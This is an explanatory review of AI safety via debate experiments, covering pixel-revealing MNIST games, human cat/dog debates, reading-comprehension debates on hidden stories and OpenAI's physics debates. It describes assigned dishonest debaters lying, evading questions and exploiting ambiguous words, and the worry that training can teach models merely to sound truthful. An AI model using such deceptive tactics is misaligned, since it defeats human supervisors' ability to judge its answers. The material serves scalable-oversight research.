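# Debate experiments with human judges on images and reading comprehension

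## What do these experiments test, and how?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two players argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Researchers have since tested the idea in a handful of experiments, usually by hiding something from the judge, such as a photograph or a short story.

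Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. They can do this for tasks they can perform themselves, such as labelling an image, and for some tasks they cannot perform. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. For harder tasks, people can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. Julian Michael, who led one of the experiments with hidden stories, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Someone who does not understand the science has no good way to rate such a report. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues,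 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training may teach a model merely to sound truthful. Researchers call the search for supervision that still works in this situation scalable oversight.

One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the supervisor may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and then needs someone to criticise the criticism. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by following this chain of criticism to its end.

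### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One player's win is the other's loss, so each player tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

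The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the player who said the most useful true thing. Both players are meant to be AI systems that learn by playing against each other, with the judge's verdicts as the training signal. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a player who lies will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. The hoped-for result is an equilibrium (a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) where both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues worry that the claim could fail if the judge already believes the lie or cannot follow the steps of the refutation. Experiments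 are needed to find out whether it holds for a given kind of judge and question.

Debates can be short because the players need not cover every consideration. Asked where to go on vacation, one player says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the weather. If the players are strong, each chooses the best reply available, so this single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have made. In the analogous setting in complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can check a single proposed proof, which is enough for problems in the class NP. By watching two perfect players debate over polynomially many turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most theorists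 think is much larger. Irving and colleagues do not expect people or trained models to reach that limit.

### A hidden source and assigned sides

A direct test of the central claim would need debaters who are more capable than the judge, but in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. It would also need questions with known answers, so that researchers could score the judge. Irving and colleagues met both needs by giving the debaters information that the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could share. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The difference in knowledge between the debaters and the judge is called the expertise gap, and this way of creating it is called the hidden-information design.

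Their paper describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the players see a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, sees only four or six of its pixels. In the other, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a human judge. Each may show the judge one pixel. Later experimenters used a story instead of an image and limited the judge's access to it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let judges skim the story under a time limit. Michael and colleagues did not let judges read it at all.

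The design only makes sense if the judge can trust what the players reveal. Irving and colleagues remark that there is no point in debating how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. In the image experiments, the players therefore cannot fake a pixel. In the story experiments, they support their arguments with short passages of the text, called snippets, and in the later ones the software marks quotes that are verbatim. Quoting also has to be limited, because debaters might otherwise show the judge the entire story, which would eliminate the expertise gap.

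Hiding a source from the judge is still a rough stand-in for a debater's superior ability. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge does not know what most of the words mean. A judge who has not read a short story is in a much better position, because they can understand any sentence a debater quotes from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that access to information is only one of the ways future models may be stronger than their supervisors.

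The experimenters also assign the answers, giving the correct one to one player, the honest debater, and a wrong one to the other, the dishonest debater. In the original game, players choose their own answers, and both may choose the truth. The experimenters changed this mainly because human players may prefer to tell the truth, and a game between two honest players would not show whether lies can win. Irving and colleagues argue that the test is still valid when one side is forced to lie. If the honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to optimal play would be honest without being assigned the truth. However, beating a clumsy liar is only weak evidence that the honest player could beat a skilled one.

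### What the score means

When one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, judge accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. The honest debater always defends that answer and wins whenever the judge picks it. If a judge is right on 80 questions out of 100, the honest debater wins 80 debates and the dishonest debater wins 20. When judges state probabilities instead of choosing outright, the answer they rate above 50% counts as their pick. If some judges abstain, the equality holds only for the questions they decide.

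A judge who guesses at random between two answers will be right half the time. If the debaters are equally skilled and the judge starts with no idea of the answer, accuracy above 50% means that the truth was easier to defend than the falsehood, which is the central claim being tested. One debater's win rate doesn't measure this, because it depends on which answers that debater was assigned. To compare how persuasive two language models are, Khan and colleagues have the models swap sides and average the results. To measure judge accuracy, they put copies of the same model on both sides.

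Judges may beat 50% accuracy without help from the arguments, because one answer sounds more likely or because the snippets are enough to identify the correct one. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison condition, such as judges who see the snippets but no arguments. Since 2023 the usual comparison has been consultancy, in which experimenters assign a single expert to argue for the correct answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge questions that expert.

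### The stories

The experiments with stories all use one dataset, QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. A typical story is about 5,000 words long. The remaining texts are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

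Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and then wrote questions with four possible answers. Two groups of readers checked every question. In the first group, five readers saw the question and answers, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose. In the second group, three or five readers read the whole text with no time limit, answered the questions, said whether each had a single best answer, and named the most tempting wrong answer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that most of the second group found ambiguous or unanswerable.

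A question went into a hard subset, which holds about half of the dataset, if most of the hurried readers got it wrong while the unhurried ones agreed on its answer. The writers earned a bonus for each such question. These questions suit a debate experiment because a careful reader can find the answer in the text, but someone who skims will usually miss it. To estimate how well people do with full access to the text, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each question in a sample. Their majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions, so even people who have read the story are not perfect judges. For a debate, the experimenters keep two of the four options, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers.

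Fiction has the further advantage that nobody can work out the plot of an invented story from general knowledge. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about an alien ship's main concern. In both answers, the aim is to deliver the passengers unharmed, and only the wrong one includes bounty hunters. Michael and colleagues could check whether judges were able to guess, because their judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate began. In 91% of debates, it was between 45% and 55%. The advantage is smaller when the judge is a language model, because the stories are in the public domain and may have been in the model's training data. To check for this, Khan and colleagues also give a model judge only the question and the two answers.

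### The main studies

In a forerunner of the story experiments, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained agents to pick the sentences of a passage that best supported a given answer. The agents made no arguments about the sentences they picked. In the two 2022 experiments, people wrote arguments in advance, and the second experiment added a round of counter-arguments. Michael and colleagues were the first to have the judge and debaters exchange messages about a story.

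More recent studies have moved away from fiction, because real supervisors usually have opinions about the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to assess factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well. They gave the debaters no hidden source and relied instead on a debater model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that was more capable than the judges in the relevant subjects.

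| Study | Year | Hidden from the judge | Debaters | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | 2018 | Handwritten digit, except 4 or 6 pixels | Search algorithm on both sides | Neural network | Same network with random pixels |
| Irving and colleagues, photographs | 2018 | Photograph of a cat or dog, except one pixel per debater | People | A person | None (informal play) |
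| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | April 2022 | Story, except for 90 seconds of access | Freelance writers | Crowdworkers | Story alone; story with snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | October 2022 | Story, except for up to 5 minutes of access per judgment | Freelance writers | Freelancers | Story with snippets |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Whole story, except quotes | People, mostly experienced debaters; GPT-4 | People | Consultancy |
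| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Whole story, except quotes | Language models | People; language models | Consultancy; question and answers alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | No story; debaters work from reference sources | GPT-4o | People with known views on COVID-19; language models | Consultancy; judge's initial answer |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Nothing | Claude Opus 4.5 | People; language models | Consultancy; judge's initial answer |

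## Did the honest player win when a neural network judged a few pixels?

The honest player won on most images. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and had two players argue about which digit an image showed. When each player could reveal three pixels and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The same judge recognised only 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Both players were search programs and the judge was a neural network, so the result is not direct evidence about human judges.

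### The judge and the rules

MNIST digits are white on a black background. Most pixels have the value zero, and the nonzero ones trace the pen stroke. Players may reveal only nonzero pixels.

The judge is a convolutional network, a type of neural network commonly used to recognise images. Irving and colleagues copied its design from a tutorial for the software library TensorFlow and changed only the input, which consists of two grids the size of the picture. One grid has a 1 for each pixel a player has revealed and a 0 everywhere else, and the other gives the brightness of the revealed pixels. The network outputs ten scores (logits), one for each digit, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability for that digit.

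Irving and colleagues trained this network on labelled digits, showing it six nonzero pixels picked at random each time. They trained a second judge the same way on four pixels. On test images, again with random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time.

They then froze both judges so that the debates could not change them. A judge that kept learning during the debates would have needed the correct labels, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

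At the start of a game, each player names a digit. The players then take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge compares only its scores for the two named digits, and the player whose digit has the higher score wins. Neither player can fake a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that mislead.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a picture of a 5. Alice, the liar, claims that it is a 6, and Bob claims that it is a 5. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, where the two digits look alike. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where a 5 has its horizontal bar and most 6s have nothing. After three pixels from each player, the judge gives 5 the higher score. Alice's pixels are real and fit a 6 well, but they also fit a 5, while Bob's fit only a 5. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is typically more likely to contain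 pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. Six pixels chosen by the two players can therefore be much more useful to the judge than six random ones, even though one player is lying.

### How the players chose their pixels

Irving and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to pick each player's pixels, without training the players. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations of the game, called rollouts. Each rollout followed a sequence of pixels to the end of the game, where the judge evaluated the result. The program then played the pixel it had tried most often for that move.

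The search has to divide its rollouts between pixels that have done well so far and pixels that it has hardly tried. For the second purpose it uses a bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + m}$$

Here *k* is the number of nonzero pixels in the image, *n* is the number of rollouts that have passed through the current position, and *m* is the number of those rollouts that then revealed the given pixel. The factor 1/*k* is the same for every pixel because the search starts with no preference among them. The paper's version also has a constant in front, which Irving and colleagues set to 1. For an image with 100 nonzero pixels and a position that 10,000 rollouts have passed through, the bonus is 1 for a pixel the search has never tried and 0.1 for one it has tried nine times.

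The paper gives only this bonus as the quantity the search maximises. It credits the method to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which adds the average result of earlier rollouts that made the same move (here, revealed the same pixel). Without that average, the search would spread its rollouts evenly regardless of the judge's evaluations, so the experimenters almost certainly included it too.

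Ten thousand rollouts cover only a small part of the game. With 100 nonzero pixels, there are about 860 billion ways to reveal six of them in order. The play was probably strong, but it only approximated perfect play.

### The results

Irving and colleagues ran the experiment with and without precommitment, which requires a player to name its answer before play starts and keep it. They also varied who moved first. The table gives the share of images on which the honest player won, next to the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

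| Pixels | First to move | Judge on random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player beat the random-pixel figure in every row, but only barely in the hardest one, where it had two pixels, moved first and faced a liar that could change its claim. Precommitment made more difference than extra pixels did, since the result was better with four pixels and precommitment than with six pixels and no precommitment.

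### Why precommitment matters

Without precommitment, the liar does not have to defend any particular digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest score out of all ten, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. A liar who starts by making a 5 look like a 6 can switch to making it look like an 8 if the honest player's pixels rule out a 6.

To model a liar who has to commit, Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies won. This is equivalent to letting the liar choose the best lie with perfect foresight. It also gives the liar a small unfair advantage, because the search is partly random and the best of nine noisy results is sometimes lucky. To reduce the noise, they played three games with different random seeds for each lie and took the mean. Without this correction, the honest player won on 87.7%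 of images with six pixels and 83.8% with four, about one point less than the figures in the table, so the correction does not account for the result.

Precommitment helps the honest player by revealing which lie to refute. The honest player can then choose pixels that count against that digit in particular, instead of needing one way of playing that holds up against all nine lies. For example, ink in the top right corner is good evidence against a 6 but poor evidence against an 8, which usually has ink there too. Against a liar committed to 8, the honest player can look elsewhere from the first move.

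Precommitment accounts for about half of debate's total gain over random pixels in the six-pixel game and more than two thirds of it in the four-pixel game. Without precommitment, the liar can switch digits without penalty, so the honest player has to argue against many possible digits with the same few pixels. Irving and colleagues think the version with precommitment is closer to the debates they have in mind, in which a player who abandons its line of argument loses.

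### Is random-pixel accuracy a fair baseline?

The comparison between 59.4% and 88.9% looks unfair at first because the judge has an easier choice in a debate. It then chooses between only two digits, rather than among all ten as it does with random pixels.

The rule that the liar wins an image if any lie succeeds removes most of this worry. For a fixed selection of pixels, the true digit beats all nine lies exactly when it has the highest of the ten scores, which is also when the judge would classify the image correctly. So the judge's 59.4% accuracy on random pixels is also the honest player's win rate against a liar who may use any of the nine lies, when both players have to accept the same random pixels.

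In the debates with precommitment, the nine games for an image can end with nine different masks, and the honest player must win all nine. If the players drew new random pixels for each lie, the liar would have nine chances to get a misleading mask, and the honest player would probably win on fewer than 59.4% of images, so the 59.4% baseline is, if anything, high.

Because of the same rule, the liar's final score of 11.1% is the share of images for which at least one lie works. A liar who named a false digit at random would win less often.

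### The advantage of moving second

Each player did better when moving second. Without precommitment, the order changed the honest player's win rate by 14 percentage points in the six-pixel game and 17 in the four-pixel game. With precommitment, it changed the win rate by about 3 points in both games.

Irving and colleagues explain the second player's advantage with a strategy-stealing argument. If the first player had a winning strategy, the second player could use the same strategy by ignoring the opponent's previous move on each turn.

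Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a more general version. They study "feature debate", a mathematical model based on the MNIST game. The debaters take turns revealing facts about the world, which play the part of pixels, and the judge can take in only a limited number of them. Suppose that Alice reveals one fact *x*, Bob reveals one fact *y*, and φ(*x*, *y*) is the judge's final confidence in Alice's answer. Then

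$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y)$$

The left side is what Alice can secure if she goes first and Bob picks the reply that hurts her most. The right side is what she gets if Bob goes first and she replies. The left side is never larger, so moving second never hurts and often helps. Kovařík and Carey choose at random who begins, and show that the debaters' best answers then lie between the beliefs the judge would reach under the two orders. If those beliefs are far apart, the outcome depends heavily on who speaks first.

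Their model also gives a condition that guarantees the truth wins. If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the correct answer depends on at most *N* facts, either debater can establish the answer alone, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee disappears when debaters can reveal fewer facts than the answer depends on. It does not cover the MNIST game, because three pixels do not determine which digit a picture shows. The model also assumes a better judge, which has the correct probability for every possible world and updates its beliefs correctly, while the MNIST network learned from random pixels and treats a liar's chosen pixels as another random sample.

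### Which lies succeeded

On random pixels, the judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern. In debates, the liar's winning claims were mostly 8 and 9. 5s were particularly easy to pass off as 8s, and 4s as 9s.

Irving and colleagues think the restriction to nonzero pixels is probably responsible. A 5 is close to an 8 with some strokes missing, and many 4s would become 9s if the writer closed the top. The best evidence against a liar who claims a digit with more strokes is a black pixel where one of those strokes should be, but the rules did not allow either player to reveal black pixels. Irving and colleagues report no test of this explanation, which would require a judge trained on black pixels as well.

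If they are right, some of the liar's wins came from a rule that the experimenters could change. The same problem can arise in debates about texts, where a debater can quote a sentence from the story but cannot use a quote to show that a sentence is missing.

### What strong search can show

The search made this a hard test for honesty in one respect, because before every move the liar tried thousands of continuations and computed exactly how the judge would respond to each. The honest player still won on most images, which is good evidence that honesty is usually the better strategy in this game with this judge.

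The same search makes the result less informative about trained debaters. A trained debater would have to choose pixels on new images using what it had learned from old ones, and it would sometimes generalise badly. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the players search directly on the test images with full access to the judge. They describe the result as the limiting case of debaters with no generalisation error. It suggests how debaters might perform after successful training, but it is not evidence that training would succeed.

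Both players also had the same number of rollouts, and a single six-pixel game could require up to 60,000 evaluations by the judge. With nine lies and three seeds, one image and one choice of first player could require as many as 1.6 million. No experimenter could consult a human judge so often, so real debaters would have to rely on a rough idea of what the judge finds convincing. Because the players had equal search budgets, the results also do not show what happens when a refutation is harder to find than the lie it refutes.

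*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that appeared later the same year, describes the MNIST results as promising. It calls for further evidence on whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when nobody can readily check the statements, and whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The MNIST experiment avoids both questions because every pixel is a fact that the judge can trust, and the players persuade only by choosing which pixels to show.

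### Would one player have done as well?

The 2018 experiment compares debate only with random pixels. Part of the gain may have come from having strong players choose the evidence, whether or not they opposed each other. Letting a single player choose a digit and all the pixels that support it would test this.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment of this kind. Each image is divided into 36 square cells, and the judge sees four of them. In the version the post calls consultancy, a single player looks for the digit and the four cells that together make the judge most confident. This player chooses its own answer, although the consultants in the story experiments have to defend an assigned one. In the debate version, one player names an answer and tries to raise the judge's confidence in it, a second player tries to lower it,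 and each reveals two cells. The programs compute perfect play exactly, so there is no search noise.

The experimenters used three image collections: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also made a "whitened" version of each, where every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so that simple statistical cues no longer reveal the answer. The table shows how often the answer was correct when the judge was frozen, as in 2018. In the two columns with players, the answer is the one the player named at the start.

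| Images | Judge, one random mask | Judge, average over all masks | Single player | Debate, alternating cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

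On ordinary MNIST, the single player closes most of the gap between random cells and debate. This suggests that selecting evidence could account for much of the 2018 gain, although the two games differ too much to subtract one result directly from the other. Debate still beats the single player on all six sets of images, by more than 20 points on some.

The second column shows the result of averaging the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 possible selections of four cells, with no player choosing any of them. This average does about as well as debate, and better on three of the six sets.

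The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly protects the judge from being fooled. Some rare combinations of cells make a frozen judge very confident of a wrong answer. A single player who searches every combination will find them, but an opponent who can reveal two cells can usually stop them from working. To check this, the experimenters varied the players' strength by having them choose at random among their best options instead of always taking the best one. As the single player became stronger, its accuracy fell from the averaged judge's 93.5% to 90.4% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 72.0% on whitened MNIST. In debate, accuracy stayed close to the averaged judge's at every strength.

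An averaged judge may be of little use outside pictures. Almost any part of a digit hints at which digit it is, but the post points out that random lines from a book will rarely answer a specific question about it. For stories, someone has to find the relevant passage.

### Should the judge learn from the debates?

The experimenters then trained judges on the masks that the players chose, with the correct labels, so that each judge could learn how its own protocol tends to mislead, and debate's advantage disappeared. On MNIST, with a judge that could also see the first player's answer, the single player was right on 94.4% of images. Debates in which each player revealed two cells at once reached between 93.3% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. Accuracy was below 89% when the players alternated single cells, and the experimenters have no clear explanation for the drop. The trained judges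 had mostly learned to believe the player's claim, but they would penalise a lie that the visible cells exposed, so the player usually had reason to name the correct digit.

The 2018 paper and *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* disagree about whether the judge should be trained during the game. Irving and colleagues kept the judge frozen because training it then requires the answers that debate is supposed to supply. The LessWrong experimenters reply that the theoretical case for debate assumes a judge who is limited only by computing power and knows that interested parties selected the evidence. If debate helps only a judge who lacks this knowledge, the theory doesn't explain why it helps. They accept that their trained judge is unrealistic, since people can learn to judge only to a limited extent.

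Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The frozen judge better represents a supervisor with fixed weaknesses, and an opponent gives that supervisor useful protection. The trained judge better tests whether debate can lead a weak judge to answers that a single adviser could not persuade it to accept. Debate did not do this on these images, though the judges were very small networks that could see only four cells.

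Another LessWrong post, *my personal research agenda version 1*, describes the same 36-cell game and reports about 95% for debate and about 90% for a single player on MNIST. The set-up and figures are so similar that the two posts should not count as independent confirmation.

The trained-judge experiments also exposed a problem with precommitment when players choose their own answers. Under one scoring rule, the payoff was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. If both players named the same digit, the payoff was zero whatever cells they revealed, so neither had any reason to choose informative ones. The first player's answers were still correct on 88% to 94% of MNIST images, but a judge who saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time, no better than with random cells. The experimenters' solution is to let the second player name its answer only after all the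 cells are visible. The 2018 experiment did not have this problem because it forced one player to lie.

### From pixels to arguments

The players in all these games reveal evidence but never comment on it. To test a minimal form of argument, the LessWrong experimenters let players attach a one-bit signal to each cell. The signals had no fixed meaning, so the judge had to learn what they meant. Players mostly used them to repeat the answer that the judge could already see, and accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, for instance, debate with two cells per turn scored 45.7% with the signals and 46.0% without.

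The post suggests that evidence games may be a poor way to study the benefits of argument, because a judge with enough computing power could work out every useful argument from the visible cells. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but cannot think it through alone, as with a long proof, whereas a judge who sees four cells of a picture mainly lacks evidence.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can now debate about images in words. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two such models see a picture and defend assigned answers to a question about it before a judge who cannot see it. In the second round, each debater lists its disagreements with the opponent and answers them by describing the position, colour and size of things in the picture. The debaters are told to base their arguments on what they observe. But the judge has only their descriptions, so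 a debater can misdescribe the picture, which no player could do in the MNIST game.

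## What happened when people played the image game?

Irving and colleagues, who designed the game, reported that the honest player usually won, but they played it informally and published no scores. They designed this second image game to test human judges and ordinary language, since the MNIST experiment had tested neither. OpenAI put a public prototype online in May 2018.

### The rules

Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge sees a blank background. Irving and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which debater argues for the cat and which for the dog.

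The debaters talk to the judge in the same room or through a text channel. They can draw rectangles on the judge's blank background to show which part of the photograph they mean. Anything they say may be false. For example, a debater can draw a box around a patch of wall and call it a nose. Each debater may also reveal one pixel per game. The website shows the pixel's true colour, so the two pixels are the only evidence the judge can trust. At the end, the judge decides who is telling the truth.

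Irving and colleagues suggest playing the same game with a Wikipedia page instead of a photograph and a single word instead of a pixel. The later story experiments resemble this version but allow more text.

### How one pixel can be enough

In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice says it is a cat, and Bob claims it is a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, and he cannot safely deny that the spot is green, because Alice could reveal it. He says that the dog is playing in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain why the green stops without contradicting anything he has already said. The debate continues until the two disagree about a particular pixel and Bob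 has no plausible answer left. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

Each debater can reveal only one pixel, but a pixel is useful even if nobody reveals it. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If it is any other colour, Bob can reveal it, prove she lied, and win. If he does not, the judge can conclude that the pixel is green. Alice can go on to describe a hundred pixels this way, because Bob could still reveal any one of them. If Bob says a true claim is false, Alice can reveal that pixel and win. Irving and colleagues therefore think the one-pixel limit hardly matters. The real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

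*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, gives another example, in which a player resigns before anyone reveals a pixel. The photograph shows a puppy. Red, the honest player, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a part of the same ear that looks like a cat's pointed ear. Red says that an ear at that angle would have a head beside it, and marks the place where the head should be, which contains only brick. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal. Red marks a rectangle there that is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

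The game favours honesty because the honest player describes the real picture, while the liar has to invent one that matches it wherever the opponent might look. If the liar's story implies a wrong colour somewhere, the honest player can narrow the dispute to that spot.

Debaters cannot narrow some disputes in this way. A single pale pixel could be part of a whisker or a glint on dark fur, and a judge who sees one grey pixel may be unable to tell whether "dark" was a lie. If a debater says that dogs never have slit-shaped pupils, no pixel in the photograph can confirm it, because the claim is about dogs in general. The judge then has to rely on common knowledge, which most people have about cats and dogs but not about the subjects for which supervisors would need debate. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex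 moral questions.

### What the informal games can show

Irving and colleagues report the results in only a few sentences. They say that lying is "extremely difficult" against players who know the game, and that the honest player usually wins. They do not say how many games they played or how many the liar won. In the acknowledgements, they thank three people for informally playing human-only versions of debate. They leave formal experiments to future work.

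OpenAI appears to have published no results from the website since then. OpenAI's code for the site, *Single pixel debate game*, is archived, with a notice that no updates are expected, and its description doesn't mention any record of games.

The informal results are also hard to interpret because people find it difficult to lie quickly. In the blog post that introduced the game, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an easy way for the judge to win, which is to give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can just describe the picture, while the liar has to invent details that don't contradict each other.

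Irving and Askell call such giveaways "tells". An AI debater might invent a consistent picture as quickly as it could describe a real one, so a win that depends on a tell is no evidence about AI debaters. They were therefore wary of running a full version without more careful design. Nobody knows how often the honest player won the informal games, or how many of those wins depended on tells.

### The case for experiments with people

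Irving and Askell nevertheless argue for many more experiments in which people play every part. Language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, but researchers could still study how well people judge debates by using human debaters in place of the AI systems, and apply the lessons later. Irving and Askell compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, except that in their version everyone knows the debaters are human.

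Irving and Askell's main worry is that debate may amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as strengths. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could reach better answers than they would alone, but one who welcomes any argument that confirms the bias would train debaters to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they do not know whether most people are above it. If most people are not, researchers might still find or train "superjudges", an idea modeled on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

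They also say that a good test needs a known answer, better-informed debaters, some facts that the judge can check, and a plausible wrong answer. A full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or one player could simply write it out. There should be no tells. The pixel game meets every condition except the last. It is also unrealistic and does not test any particular bias.

Irving and Askell warn that experts may be poor liars, because most of them have practised only telling the truth about their subject. They describe two informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. The first was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, or roughly, whether random numbers let a computer solve more problems efficiently. The judge picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. They had said little during the debate,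 so the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding to correct it.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical formula true. Nobody has proved an answer. Both experts held the same view, but one of them argued against it. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. The honest expert quoted the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and argued that a step in the liar's algorithm broke that rule. The judge and several people who read the transcript afterwards identified the liar. Irving and Askell say the transcript is only an illustration and should not count as data.

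### OpenAI's physics debates

In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work from the second half of 2019 in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*.

The team tried questions about a text from which the judge saw only quotes, as Michael and colleagues later did with stories. Barnes and colleagues settled instead on puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*, partly because these require concepts that confuse the judge. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

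At first the debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show many transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline resembles consultancy, except that the judge cannot ask questions. The team gave up this plan, partly because the workers rushed. However, the debates were also unreliable with intelligent, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

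The main problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. They ignored them, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed a reply. The dishonest side also often steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. Evasion is harder in the pixel game, because a question about the colour of a particular spot has a plain answer.

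The liar could also use ambiguous words to avoid refutation. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does sink and displace more water, but this does not make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they do not. The debater could switch to whichever meaning was safer at the time.

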